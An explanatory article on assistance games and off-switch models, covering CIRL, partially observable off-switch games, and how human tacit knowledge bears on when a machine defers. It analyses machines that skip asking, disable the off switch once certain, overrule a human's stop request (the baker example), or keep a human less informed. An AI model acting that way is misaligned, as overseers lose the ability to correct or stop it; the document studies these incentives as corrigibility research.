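# Human knowledge and skill in assistance games

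## What an assistance game is and what it assumes the human knows

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing what she wants. Two players, a human and a machine, act in the same environment and receive the same payoff. The human's wishes determine that payoff, and only she knows them. The machine starts with a guess about her wishes and improves it by watching what she does. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use the model to work out how a helpful machine should behave while it is unsure of its goal, including when it should act and when it should leave a decision to the person.

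*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, and many papers still call it by that title or its initials, CIRL. In the older technique of inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and computes a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, under which the observed behaviour would be the best available. The paper raises two objections to this technique. A robot that watches people in the morning will correctly infer that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that the person acts as if alone, whereas someone who wants help making coffee would do better to explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are. Giving both players the person's reward as their payoff answers both objections, because the machine then gains by learning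 what the person wants, which gives the person a reason to teach it.

### The rules of the game

Formally, an assistance game has a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the machine, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters. A reward parameter, θ, is the hidden quantity that determines what the human wants. The reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) assigns a number to each combination of a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ. The remaining parts are a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

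The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ. Only the human observes θ, but both players know the distribution it was drawn from. At each step, the human and the machine observe the current state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. θ stays fixed while the state changes. A policy is a rule that determines a player's action from what that player has observed so far, and the optimal policy pair is the human policy and machine policy that together give the highest expected payoff.

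A small example from the same paper shows why the best human policy can differ from ordinary competent behaviour. A person and a robot make office supplies. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes ninety paperclips, ninety staples or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make ninety more, worth 45.9 to her, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make fifty of each, worth 50. She therefore does better overall by making one of each. Making staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so the two choices are equally good at θ = 41/92. She makes one of each when θ is between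 41/92 and 51/92, though an expert working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that such a game can be reduced to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single planner who cannot see part of the situation. When two cooperating players each hold private information, finding their best joint plan generally takes an infeasible amount of computation, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Here the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. The machine therefore needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each possible value. This result depends on the human having no other private information.

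### Why it pays a machine to wait

The best-known result about assistance games concerns a version with a single decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually does worse on that goal once it is off, which gives it a reason to disable the switch. The paper considers a machine whose goal is the human's utility, U, but which does not know what U is.

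In the off-switch game the machine has one action available. It may take the action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. The shared payoffs are these:

| Machine's choice | Human stops it | Human allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore gives the machine U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which averages to E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value under the machine's belief. Deciding alone, it has to settle on one option for all cases, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is

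Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative, because choosing the better option in each case does at least as well on average as making one choice for all cases. It is strictly positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Waiting helps because the human's choice gives information about the sign of U, not because the set-up rewards obedience. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give a mixture of U and 0, and the machine could always do at least as well by choosing whichever of the two had the higher expected value.

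*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats Stuart Russell's example of a software assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant's belief about the value of the booking is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, the user approves with probability 0.6, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. When the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking straight away is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still has an incentive to ask, but only a small one.

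The reasoning resembles a theorem I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. His proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real machines will meet either condition. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and a machine built to give extra weight to worst cases may sometimes avoid free information. There are also problems on the human's side of the game, which are easier to see in a worked example than in the general formula.

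### A baker, a robot and a batch of dough

Suppose a bakery robot can either load a batch of dough into the oven or hold back. If the dough is ready, loading it is worth +4. If it is not, loading spoils the batch and is worth −6. Holding back is worth 0. The robot cannot tell whether the dough is ready and gives each possibility a probability of one half.

If the robot decides alone, loading the dough is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1 on average and holding back is worth 0, so it holds back. If it instead defers to a baker who can tell by touch whether the dough is ready, then half the time she finds it ready and lets the robot load it, for +4. The other half she stops the robot, for 0. Deferring is therefore worth 2 on average, and this gain comes entirely from the baker's ability to judge the dough.

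Suppose the baker misjudges the dough with probability ε, whether or not it is ready. Ready dough then earns 4 only with probability 1 − ε, and unready dough loses 6 with probability ε, so deferring to her is worth ½ × 4(1 − ε) − ½ × 6ε = 2 − 5ε. Deferring is better than holding back as long as ε is below 0.4, which includes a baker who is wrong one time in three.

How much error the robot should put up with depends on how sure it already is. The table changes only the robot's starting belief.

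| Probability that the dough is ready | Best the robot can do alone | Deferring to a faultless baker | Deferring pays while her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (hold back) | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0 (either) | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 (load) | 3.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 (load) | 3.8 | 0.07 |

At a probability of 0.6, the robot is indifferent between its own two options, so it is worth consulting anyone who is right more than half the time. At 0.95, the baker has to be right more than 93% of the time to be worth waiting for. Errors can also come from the communication channel. Neth considers one that occasionally turns a yes into a no, and the robot's calculation is the same as when the baker misjudges.

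In this slightly irregular example, the baker and the robot agree completely that they want good bread, but she knows a fact about the dough that the robot doesn't. The formula for Δ still works, because U is only a number and the result is the same whether the robot is uncertain about her wishes or about the world. The full assistance game treats these two kinds of uncertainty differently. θ is hidden from the robot, but both can observe the state, which includes the condition of the dough, so the robot would see that condition as well as she does. In a footnote to the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a machine that knew the human's utility function exactly might still need an off switch, since she may have some "key datum" that it lacks. The paper's main model doesn't represent such a datum separately.

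### What goes into "the human knows"

In the standard game, "the human knows what she wants" is shorthand for several assumptions that could fail independently of one another.

One assumption is that the human knows θ, the parameters of her reward function, completely from the first move, and that θ stays fixed. A human modelled this way is a utility oracle, meaning she can always return the true value of an option. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she cannot correctly write down her utility function, which is why the machine has to learn from her choices. The model therefore allows for a person who can't state her utility function, but not for one who also can't reliably consult it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more radical objection, drawn from Isaiah Berlin, that if some human values cannot be measured against each other, there is no true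 utility function to find. Being uncertain about which function a person has does not make a machine uncertain about whether she has one. A less radical difficulty is that people often discover what they like by trying things, and modelling this requires a different game, in which the human learns her own reward as she acts.

The human also sees the state of the world. The definition gives both players a full view of it, so she has nothing to discover about it and knows nothing about it that the machine doesn't. Most real expertise is hard to fit into this definition. A baker, nurse or mechanic is useful largely because of what she notices, which is more naturally described as a private observation, a signal about the world that only one player receives.

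Then she chooses well. In the simplest versions she is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this is untenable in many situations and give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler alone on board, which should certainly not offer the toddler a big red off switch. To cover the middle ground they use a noisy chooser of a kind usually known as Boltzmann-rational. She picks better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. (The off-switch paper puts its β in the denominator, so there a large value means more noise.)

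For a machine whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive an exact expression for the gain from waiting:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if her interventions were random. The first term is what it gains because they are not random, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. A machine with little uncertainty should therefore act without deferring to an erratic human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later showed that the analysis does not need the bell curve or the Boltzmann formula. It characterises the machine's choice for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the choice depends on five statistics.

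The Boltzmann formula, however, assumes that a person starts from the right values and errs only when choosing between them, so her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With β = 0.5, the baker wrongly stops ready dough about 12% of the time, where a mistake lowers the payoff by 4, and wrongly allows unready dough about 5% of the time, where it lowers the payoff by 6. A real baker's mistakes would mostly arise before the choice, when she judges the dough. On a cold morning, unready dough may feel much like ready dough, however expensive the batch is. The simple ε of the previous section is mathematically cruder but arguably describes her better.

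The last assumption is that the true θ lies in the set Θ of possibilities the machine already considers, and that the machine's prior, its starting probabilities, is reasonable. The human's actions can only change the probabilities the machine assigns within Θ, so the machine can't learn from them about a consideration the designers left out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's result that a machine with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance.

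Recent papers still make these assumptions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) let only the human observe θ and give both players the same set Θ and the same prior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preference differ from round to round, but still defines her policy as a mapping from a private preference to an action.

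### What full information buys

These assumptions have considerable benefits. The clearest is a speed-up that Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

In their kitchen example, a human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, but the robot doesn't know which. At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one ingredient or do nothing. The original reduction to a POMDP requires a planner to choose, at each step, an action for the robot and a decision rule for the human, which lists what she would do for each possible value of the reward parameter θ. The number of such rules is the number of her actions raised to the power of the number of possible rewards. With two ingredients she has three actions, so there are 9 rules for two recipes and 729 for six. Each rule must then be combined with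 each of the robot's three actions.

Malik and colleagues saw that most of this search is unnecessary because the human is "a full information agent". The planner works backwards from the final step and evaluates candidate plans for the robot, each consisting of a first action and a follow-up for everything the human might do next. The human knows the state and θ, so for each plan the planner can calculate the Q-value of each of her actions, which is what the action would be worth to her given how the robot would respond. The planner then keeps her best action and discards the other rules. This leaves only the robot's three actions to search, and they prove that the result is still optimal.

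With three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11, making the new one roughly 3,500 times faster. The standard method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one solved the problem with six in about a third of a second.

The same step removes the need to assume that she is rational. The planner can use any model of how she chooses, Boltzmann or otherwise, as long as her probabilities of acting depend on her Q-values. The paper then compares two kinds of human. A literal human acts only to get the task done. A pedagogic human also chooses her actions to inform the robot: if she wants soup, she reaches for the tomatoes, which no sandwich needs, and if she wants a sandwich, she may stand still for a turn, which doesn't help make the meal but signals her goal to a robot that expects this. With four recipes, pairs with a pedagogic human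 made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when her choices were noisy. With a literal human, the figure was about 70% if she was rational and 40% if she was not.

The percentages come from simulated humans in a toy kitchen, so they shouldn't be given much weight. The assumptions about the human matter more here. Malik and colleagues can let her choose badly because they still assume she knows the true θ and the true state, so the Q-values she chooses among are correct. If she saw only part of the state, the planner could no longer compute her Q-values this way, because it would also have to track what she has and hasn't noticed. Mistakes in observation are therefore harder to model in this framework than mistakes in choice.

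### How the human's knowledge gets used up

There is a further consequence of storing everything the human knows in θ. Since θ never changes, the machine can finish learning it.

Suppose that in the bakery example the dough is plainly ready, but the robot doesn't know whether the baker likes her loaves dark. Baking them dark is worth +4 if she does and −6 if she doesn't, with even odds at the start. On the first day, deferring to her is worth 2, as before. If she never errs, her answer tells the robot θ, so Δ is zero from the second day on. If the robot were instead unsure whether the dough was ready, with a fresh batch each morning and no way to feel it, deferring would be worth 2 every day.

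If the baker makes mistakes, the robot can have reason to overrule her. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, independently each day. After one yes, the robot puts the probability that she likes dark loaves at 0.9. Baking dark without asking is then worth 3.0, and asking and doing as she says is worth 3.18, so the robot should still ask. After a second yes, the probability is nearly 0.99. Counting only the current batch, baking dark without asking is now worth 3.88 and deferring to her is worth 3.55, so the robot should stop deferring. If she told it to stop on the third day, the robot would, by the same calculation, treat her objection as a mistake and bake the loaves dark.

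The off-switch paper contains this result in general form. As the machine's uncertainty shrinks to zero, so does Δ. For a machine that is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then it yields no more than the machine's own best choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if deferring carries any penalty, a machine that is certain of U and faces a rational human ends up worse off by exactly that penalty when it defers.

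Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply to Russell's group at Berkeley from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation. It illustrates the problem with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but is unsure what that colour is. The machine has a reason to attend to people until it has worked out the colour, but it is already certain that it should make paperclips. Critics also argue that a machine that can foresee being certain later may already prefer to keep itself running and gather the evidence by other means, without giving people the chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this possibility themselves. In their game the human's decision at the switch is the only source of information about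 U, and they point out that if other sources were available, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs to, and then decide.

If the machine has learned the true θ, and θ is all there was to know, then by the model's standards nothing is lost when it stops waiting for the human. The baker gets her dark loaves, even on the day she misspoke. The problem arises when the machine is certain but wrong. If Θ, the set of candidate rewards, never included the true one, the machine will settle on the best of the wrong candidates and stop taking the human's input into account, as confidently as if it had been right.

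Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried. He argues that a human request to shut down is evidence that continuing may lead to something terrible, that a machine which cares about human preferences will update on this evidence, and that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is one standard way to get this behaviour. This seems right as a reply to the idea that machines must by nature resist being switched off. But it doesn't quite address the problem of fully updated deference, because a request influences the machine only to the extent that the machine thinks the human might know something it doesn't. If everything she knows is θ and the machine has learned θ, her request gives it no new information.

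Much therefore depends on whether there is anything else for her to know. The footnote about the key datum suggests that there is, and people who study human skill have long thought so.

### Knowledge that shows in the doing

Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably in acting or judging but cannot fully state, such as how to ride a bicycle. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds. The first is tacit only because nobody has spelled it out. The second belongs to the body, like balance. The third belongs to a society and comes only from living in it, like the sense of how to behave in traffic. Collins holds that the first two could in principle be made explicit but that the third cannot, as far as anyone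 can foresee. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, he says that much of a master baker's work can be mechanised, but that judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable cannot. If he is right, a good enough sensor might one day replace the baker's fingers but not all of her judgement.

Two terms related to tacit knowledge are situated knowledge and skill. Situated knowledge depends on being in the situation. A baker pressing this morning's dough learns things she could not have told anyone the night before. A skill is a reliable mapping from situations to good actions, whether or not the person who has it can state the goal or the rule behind it. The standard assistance game handles one narrow case quite well, that of a person who cannot write her preferences down but acts on them faithfully. It leaves out what she learns by touch, and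 it cannot represent someone who acts well without consulting any table of values. Researchers have since built models that relax the standard assumptions one or two at a time. For each model, the questions are whether it captures knowledge that shows only in action or assumes that knowledge away, and what this implies about when a machine should leave the decision to the person.

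## A human who sees something the machine cannot

The standard assistance game leaves out what a baker learns by pressing the dough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of knowledge. It keeps the single decision of the off-switch game, but each player sees only part of the situation, so the human and the machine may each have information the other lacks. The machine still has the same goal as the human, and she is still perfectly rational. Even so, the pair sometimes does best if the machine goes ahead without asking her.

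### The rules

The game begins with a random draw of a state from a finite list, with probabilities that both players know. The state includes everything that affects the payoff. Each player then receives a private observation that depends on the state. The observations may be noisy and may overlap.

The moves are the same as in the original off-switch game. The machine acts, shuts itself down or waits. The human moves only if the machine waits, and she then either allows the action or switches the machine off. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends only on the state and whether the action went ahead, so consulting the human carries no penalty. In the examples below, the payoff is 0 whenever the action doesn't go ahead.

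Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair. In effect, the two players agree beforehand on what each will do in every situation, and then observe different parts of the world.

In the standard game, a separate reward parameter θ represents what the human wants. Garber and colleagues make θ part of the state and let the human observe it along with everything else she observes. Her wishes and her other observations therefore enter the model in the same way, as facts that she has and the machine lacks. The original off-switch game is the special case in which the machine observes nothing that she doesn't.

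### Deleting some files

Suppose the human wants the machine's help deleting some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine obtains code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. Only the machine can tell which it has. Code that works has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0, which is faster. Modern code crashes version 1.0, for a payoff of −5. Legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, for a payoff of −1.

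| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human has to decide knowing her version but not the type of code. On version 1.0, letting the code run is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 5 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2, so she allows it. The pair earns 0 half the time and an average of 2 the other half, for an overall average of 1.

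If the machine runs legacy code without asking, it earns 3 or loses 1, for an average of 1. If it waits for the human when it has modern code, the human stops it on version 1.0, which earns 0, and allows it on version 2.0, which earns 5, for an average of 2.5. With these policies, the human and machine together average 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

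The machine does better by not asking about legacy code, because the human would give the wrong answer on both versions. She would stop it on version 1.0, where it would have earned 3, and allow it on version 2.0, where it would lose 1. Her reasoning is sound, but she can't see which type of code is waiting for approval. On each version she has to give one answer for both types, so she gives the answer that suits modern code, where more is at stake.

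The same payoffs give the value of every plan the machine could follow, if the human responds to each as well as she can.

| When the machine waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 |
| Only with legacy code | 0.75 |
| Always | 1.00 |
| Only with modern code | 1.75 |

If the human and the machine could pool what they know, they would earn 2. The best plan earns 1.25 more than never asking, so consulting the human is valuable here. But requiring the machine to always ask would reduce that gain by 0.75.

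### When one player knows everything the other knows

In the original off-switch game this can't happen, because the machine has no information that the human lacks. Garber and colleagues state the general condition in terms of redundant observations. The machine's observation is redundant if learning it would not change your beliefs about the state once you know what the human saw. Suppose a bakery robot has only a blurred photograph of the dough that the baker is holding. Even if she has never looked at the photograph, she would learn nothing she needs from it.

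They prove in Proposition 4.3 that if the machine's observation is redundant, the machine always waits in some optimal policy pair, and if the human's observation is redundant, the machine never waits in some optimal policy pair. The pair therefore loses nothing by leaving the decision to a player who knows everything the other knows, even if that player doesn't know the full state.

The proof for the human's side starts by giving the machine an exact copy of what she saw. This extra information can't lower the best payoff the pair can reach. Since both now have the same information, she can make any decision the two could have made together, so it is optimal for the machine to always wait. A machine that always waits doesn't use what it sees, so this plan earns just as much without the copy and is optimal there too.

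The baker in the previous section, who misjudged dough one time in ten, wasn't worth waiting for when the robot was already 95% sure the dough was ready, because she acted on touch alone. A rational baker in this game would know how often her touch misleads her, and would know the odds as well as the robot does. If the dough felt unready, she would work out that it was still ready with a probability of about 0.68 and that loading it was worth about 0.8, so she would let the robot go ahead. The robot would then lose nothing by waiting for her. The proposition therefore holds even if the human's senses are poor, provided she knows exactly how poor they are. That is a lot to ask of someone whose skill is largely tacit, and the proposition gives no guarantee for a person who trusts her touch too much or too little.

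Most working pairs are somewhere in between. For example, the baker knows the dough, while the robot may have a temperature reading from the back of the oven.

### Why a machine may consult a better-informed human less

The machine can always wait for a human who knows everything it knows, and need never wait for one who knows nothing it doesn't, but it does not always wait more when the human knows more. Garber and colleagues prove this using a variant of the file game with three equally likely versions of the operating system. The code is either type A, which works on versions 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works on versions 1.1 and 2.0.

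| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 2, she should always allow the code. If it is a 1, the four possible payoffs average −3/4, so she should stop it. The machine's best policy is then to wait with both types of code, and the pair earns 1.

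If she can see the full version number, she should stop the code on version 1.0, since −5 outweighs +1, and allow it on version 1.1, since +3 outweighs −2. Both choices are right for type B code but wrong for type A, which she stops when its payoff would be +1 and allows when its payoff is −2. The machine therefore runs type A code without asking her and waits for her decision only with type B. The payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and the machine consults her half as often.

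When she couldn't tell 1.0 from 1.1, her cautious answers worked reasonably well for both types of code. Now that she can, she is able to give much better answers about type B, but she has to give the same answers about type A, where they do harm. Garber and colleagues explain the general mechanism using the sets of states in which the action goes ahead. New information makes new sets possible, and the players switch to the best one, which may require more waiting or less.

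Giving the machine less information can also, surprisingly, make it consult the human less often. In another of their examples, a machine offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, though its fixes sometimes introduce new ones. A novice gains from the offer however many bugs there are, while an expert gains only if there are many. The programmer knows her own level, and the machine sees the bugs. A machine that can tell few, some and many bugs apart waits for her answer when there are few or some. One that can tell only few from more than few waits only when there are few, so it asks half as often, and the payoff drops from 11/6 to 5/3.

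In all these cases, better information never lowers the payoff as long as both players play optimally. This is the two-player counterpart of Good's theorem that free information never hurts. But players who know less in total can sometimes do better. Suppose that acting earns 2 if two tossed coins landed differently and loses 1 if they landed the same way. If each player sees one coin, the best they can average is 3/4. If the machine sees nothing and the human learns only whether the coins match, they can average 1, because the machine always waits and the human acts only when the coins differ. The human knows whether to act, even though neither player knows how either coin landed. A baker has this kind of knowledge when she feels that the dough is ready but couldn't say how much of that is due to warmth and how much to time.

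### Waiting as a signal

The human also learns something when the machine waits. If she knows that it runs legacy code without asking, she can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues suggest that waiting is implicit communication that carries one bit of information to the human, and that the machine may ask less often to make its questions more informative.

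This is true, but it doesn't explain the examples so far. In the first file game, the human stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0 whether or not she draws the inference. Garber and colleagues show that the three-version and bug-fixing results also hold for a human who ignores the machine's behaviour and decides only on what she has seen. The machine asks less often in those cases because her answers would be wrong, and she would give the same answers whether or not she considered its behaviour.

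The signal does matter in an example they use to make a different point. The human sees the row, the machine sees the column, and all six cells are equally likely.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

More information can make the pair worse off if the human ignores what the machine's waiting reveals. If she can tell only whether she is in row 3, she allows the action in the other two rows, where it is worth 1/4 on average. The machine waits in column A and shuts itself down in column B, and the pair earns 1/2. If she can tell all three rows apart, she stops the action in row 2, where it is worth −1/2 on average. The machine's waiting doesn't change her decision, so its best policy is to wait in both columns, and the pair earns only 1/3.

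A human who understood the machine's policy would avoid this loss. She would reason that the machine asks only in column A, where row 2 is worth +2, and would allow the action there, which brings the payoff back to 1/2. The harm arises when the human sees more but does not consider why the machine is asking.

People may well ignore the machine in this way. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about each other, and ignoring the machine corresponds to reasoning one step ahead. They also prove that finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large game. But a human who ignores the machine has a policy that is easy to compute. The example implies that a helpful machine could have a reason to keep such a person less informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and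 colleagues (2025) study that possibility in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how ignoring a robot's signal can lead to harm when asking carries a penalty. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. To her, the retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 0.3, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. If she infers nothing from the robot's question, asking her wouldn't change her decision and would carry a penalty of 100. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, even though it has detected the hazard. If the two had agreed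 that the robot would ask only when it had detected a hazard, its question would have led her to stop it.

Tong also lets the game repeat. An operator who ignores questions still sees the toppled stacks, and after enough of them she becomes suspicious of the robot's proposals. The robot can speed this up by asking anyway, if she takes the question into account from the next round on. Either way, at least one bad grasp goes ahead before she learns. The operator knows exactly what she wants but has no private knowledge about the shelf or the rest of the warehouse. The model is therefore useful for studying a machine with hidden knowledge but of little use for studying a skilled person.

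### Putting it into words

So far the human could only say yes or no. Garber and colleagues next add a round of messages. After the players see their observations and before the machine acts, each player sends one message from a fixed list. Sending a message does not itself change the payoffs. The messages have no built-in meaning, so the players can agree beforehand on what each one stands for.

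If the human can send at least as many different messages as there are things she might observe, some optimal policy pair has the machine never wait (their Corollary 5.6). This follows from the result about redundant observations, because once she has reported everything she saw, she no longer knows anything that the machine doesn't. In the first file game, two words are enough for her to say which version she has. The machine then runs the code if it is compatible, and the pair earns the full 2 without any request for approval. By the same corollary, if the machine can report everything it saw, some optimal policy pair has it always wait, which also earns 2 in the file game. When both can report everything, the model gives no reason to prefer one decision-maker to the other.

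In this model, therefore, a machine needs to wait for the human only if she can perceive more than she can report. The game represents a person who knows more than she can tell in only one way, by giving her a vocabulary smaller than the set of things she can perceive.

In the three-version game, waiting makes up for missing words. The table lists the best average payoff for the case where the human sees her full version number and the machine sends no messages.

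| Messages available to the human | If the machine may not wait | If it may wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (she is effectively silent) | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| 3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

With two messages, she can use one for version 1.0 and the other for "1.1 or 2.0". That is enough information if the machine has type B code. If it has type A code and receives "1.1 or 2.0", running the code could lose 2 or earn 3, so it waits for her to say yes or no. With three messages, she can name the exact version, so waiting adds nothing.

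Her yes or no is a very short message that she sends late, about one particular action. This fits one aspect of tacit knowledge fairly well, since a baker who can't describe the condition of the dough may still be able to say "not yet" when the robot reaches for the tray.

A small vocabulary is a poor explanation of why people can't explain their skills, though, because words aren't scarce. If a baker can distinguish fifty conditions of dough, the bakery can number them from 1 to 50, and by the corollary the robot then never needs to wait for her. In practice this would probably fail, because she may be unable to sort doughs into fifty kinds while standing back from the work, and because the robot wouldn't know what to do with a dough of kind 37. The model excludes both difficulties by assuming that the human always knows which observation she has had and can attach any label to it, and that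 the machine knows from the start what every observation implies for the payoff. The model instead captures a limit on how much she can transmit, such as a shortage of time or a crude interface. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human's message is a set of choices she has made, which is closer to showing than to telling, but those choices reveal her preferences rather than a fact like the state of the dough.

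### Fewer words, less deference

Garber and colleagues show in Proposition 5.8 that the machine sometimes defers less to a person who can explain less. In their example, the human sees one of four rows and the machine sees one of five columns, with all combinations equally likely.

| | X | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +10 | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| Row 2 | −30 | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
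| Row 3 | +10 | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 4 | −30 | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

Suppose the human can't send any informative message. The players' priority is to collect the two payoffs of 10 without ever losing 30. To do that, the machine must wait in column X, and she must allow the action in rows 1 and 3 and stop it in rows 2 and 4. She has only one answer per row, so her answers must be the same in every other column. If the machine also waited in column B, she would allow the action in row 3 and lose 30. The machine therefore shuts itself down in columns A to D. It waits one time in five, and the pair earns 1 on average.

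Now suppose she can say "low" for rows 1 and 2 and "high" for rows 3 and 4. If the machine is in column B and hears "low", only rows 1 and 2 are possible, and her answers for those rows happen to be right, so the machine can safely ask her. The same is true in column D after "high". In column A after "low" and in column C after "high", the machine can act without asking. The action goes ahead in every good case and no bad one, the payoff rises to 1.3, and the machine waits two times in five.

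Without her two words, the machine would therefore consult her half as often. A few words of context can make it safe to rely on a person's yes or no, because they let the machine identify the cases in which the answer fits its question. If the person can't give that context, the machine may do better to drop the action than to ask about it. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the machine itself say more can lead it to wait less.

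The payoffs in this example are contrived, with losses of 30 placed exactly where they are needed. That is fine for proving that something can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does. Garber and colleagues list as an open question whether examples like theirs arise frequently in the real world.

### Limits and later work

Garber and colleagues state their other assumptions. The game lasts one round. Asking does not lower the payoff, a condition they note is also necessary for the main results of the original off-switch game. Both players want the same thing and know the rules, and the human is rational except when she ignores the machine. They study only the best possible policies, so a machine that learned its policy imperfectly might behave differently.

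A more basic objection is that if the machine skips a question only when this raises the human's expected payoff, it isn't obvious why anyone should mind. They reply that it is useful to understand when machines avoid the off switch, whether or not avoiding it is bad, and that the payoff function may leave out part of what the human cares about. The second reply seems stronger. In the first file game, acting alone on legacy code is better only if −1 accounts for everything she loses from a failed deletion. If she also minds that a program ran on her computer without her permission, acting alone could be worse, and the machine would have no way to find out.

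Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adopts the game and designs the machine to avoid the problem. The machine ranks several goals, with waiting for the human first and success at the task last, so no task payoff can lead it to skip the question. In the first file game such a machine would always wait, and the pair would earn 1 instead of 7/4, unless the machine could also tell her which type of code it had. Nayebi does let the machine send messages, which must be true. Nayebi also proves that a machine can satisfy every condition for accepting correction and still leave the human worse off on average. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes that the human stops every action she has reason to think is worse than switching the machine off, so the result again depends on her judgement.

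Other follow-up work relaxes different assumptions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) allows many rounds and penalizes asking, but neither player has private information. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that several machines, each of which would wait if alone, may fail to wait when they act together. The human in that game sees the true value of every option, so she is again a utility oracle, though she sometimes chooses badly. Of these successors, only Nayebi's keeps a human with private observations of the world, and there the machine waits regardless of how useful those observations are.

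## An assistant that can change what the human sees

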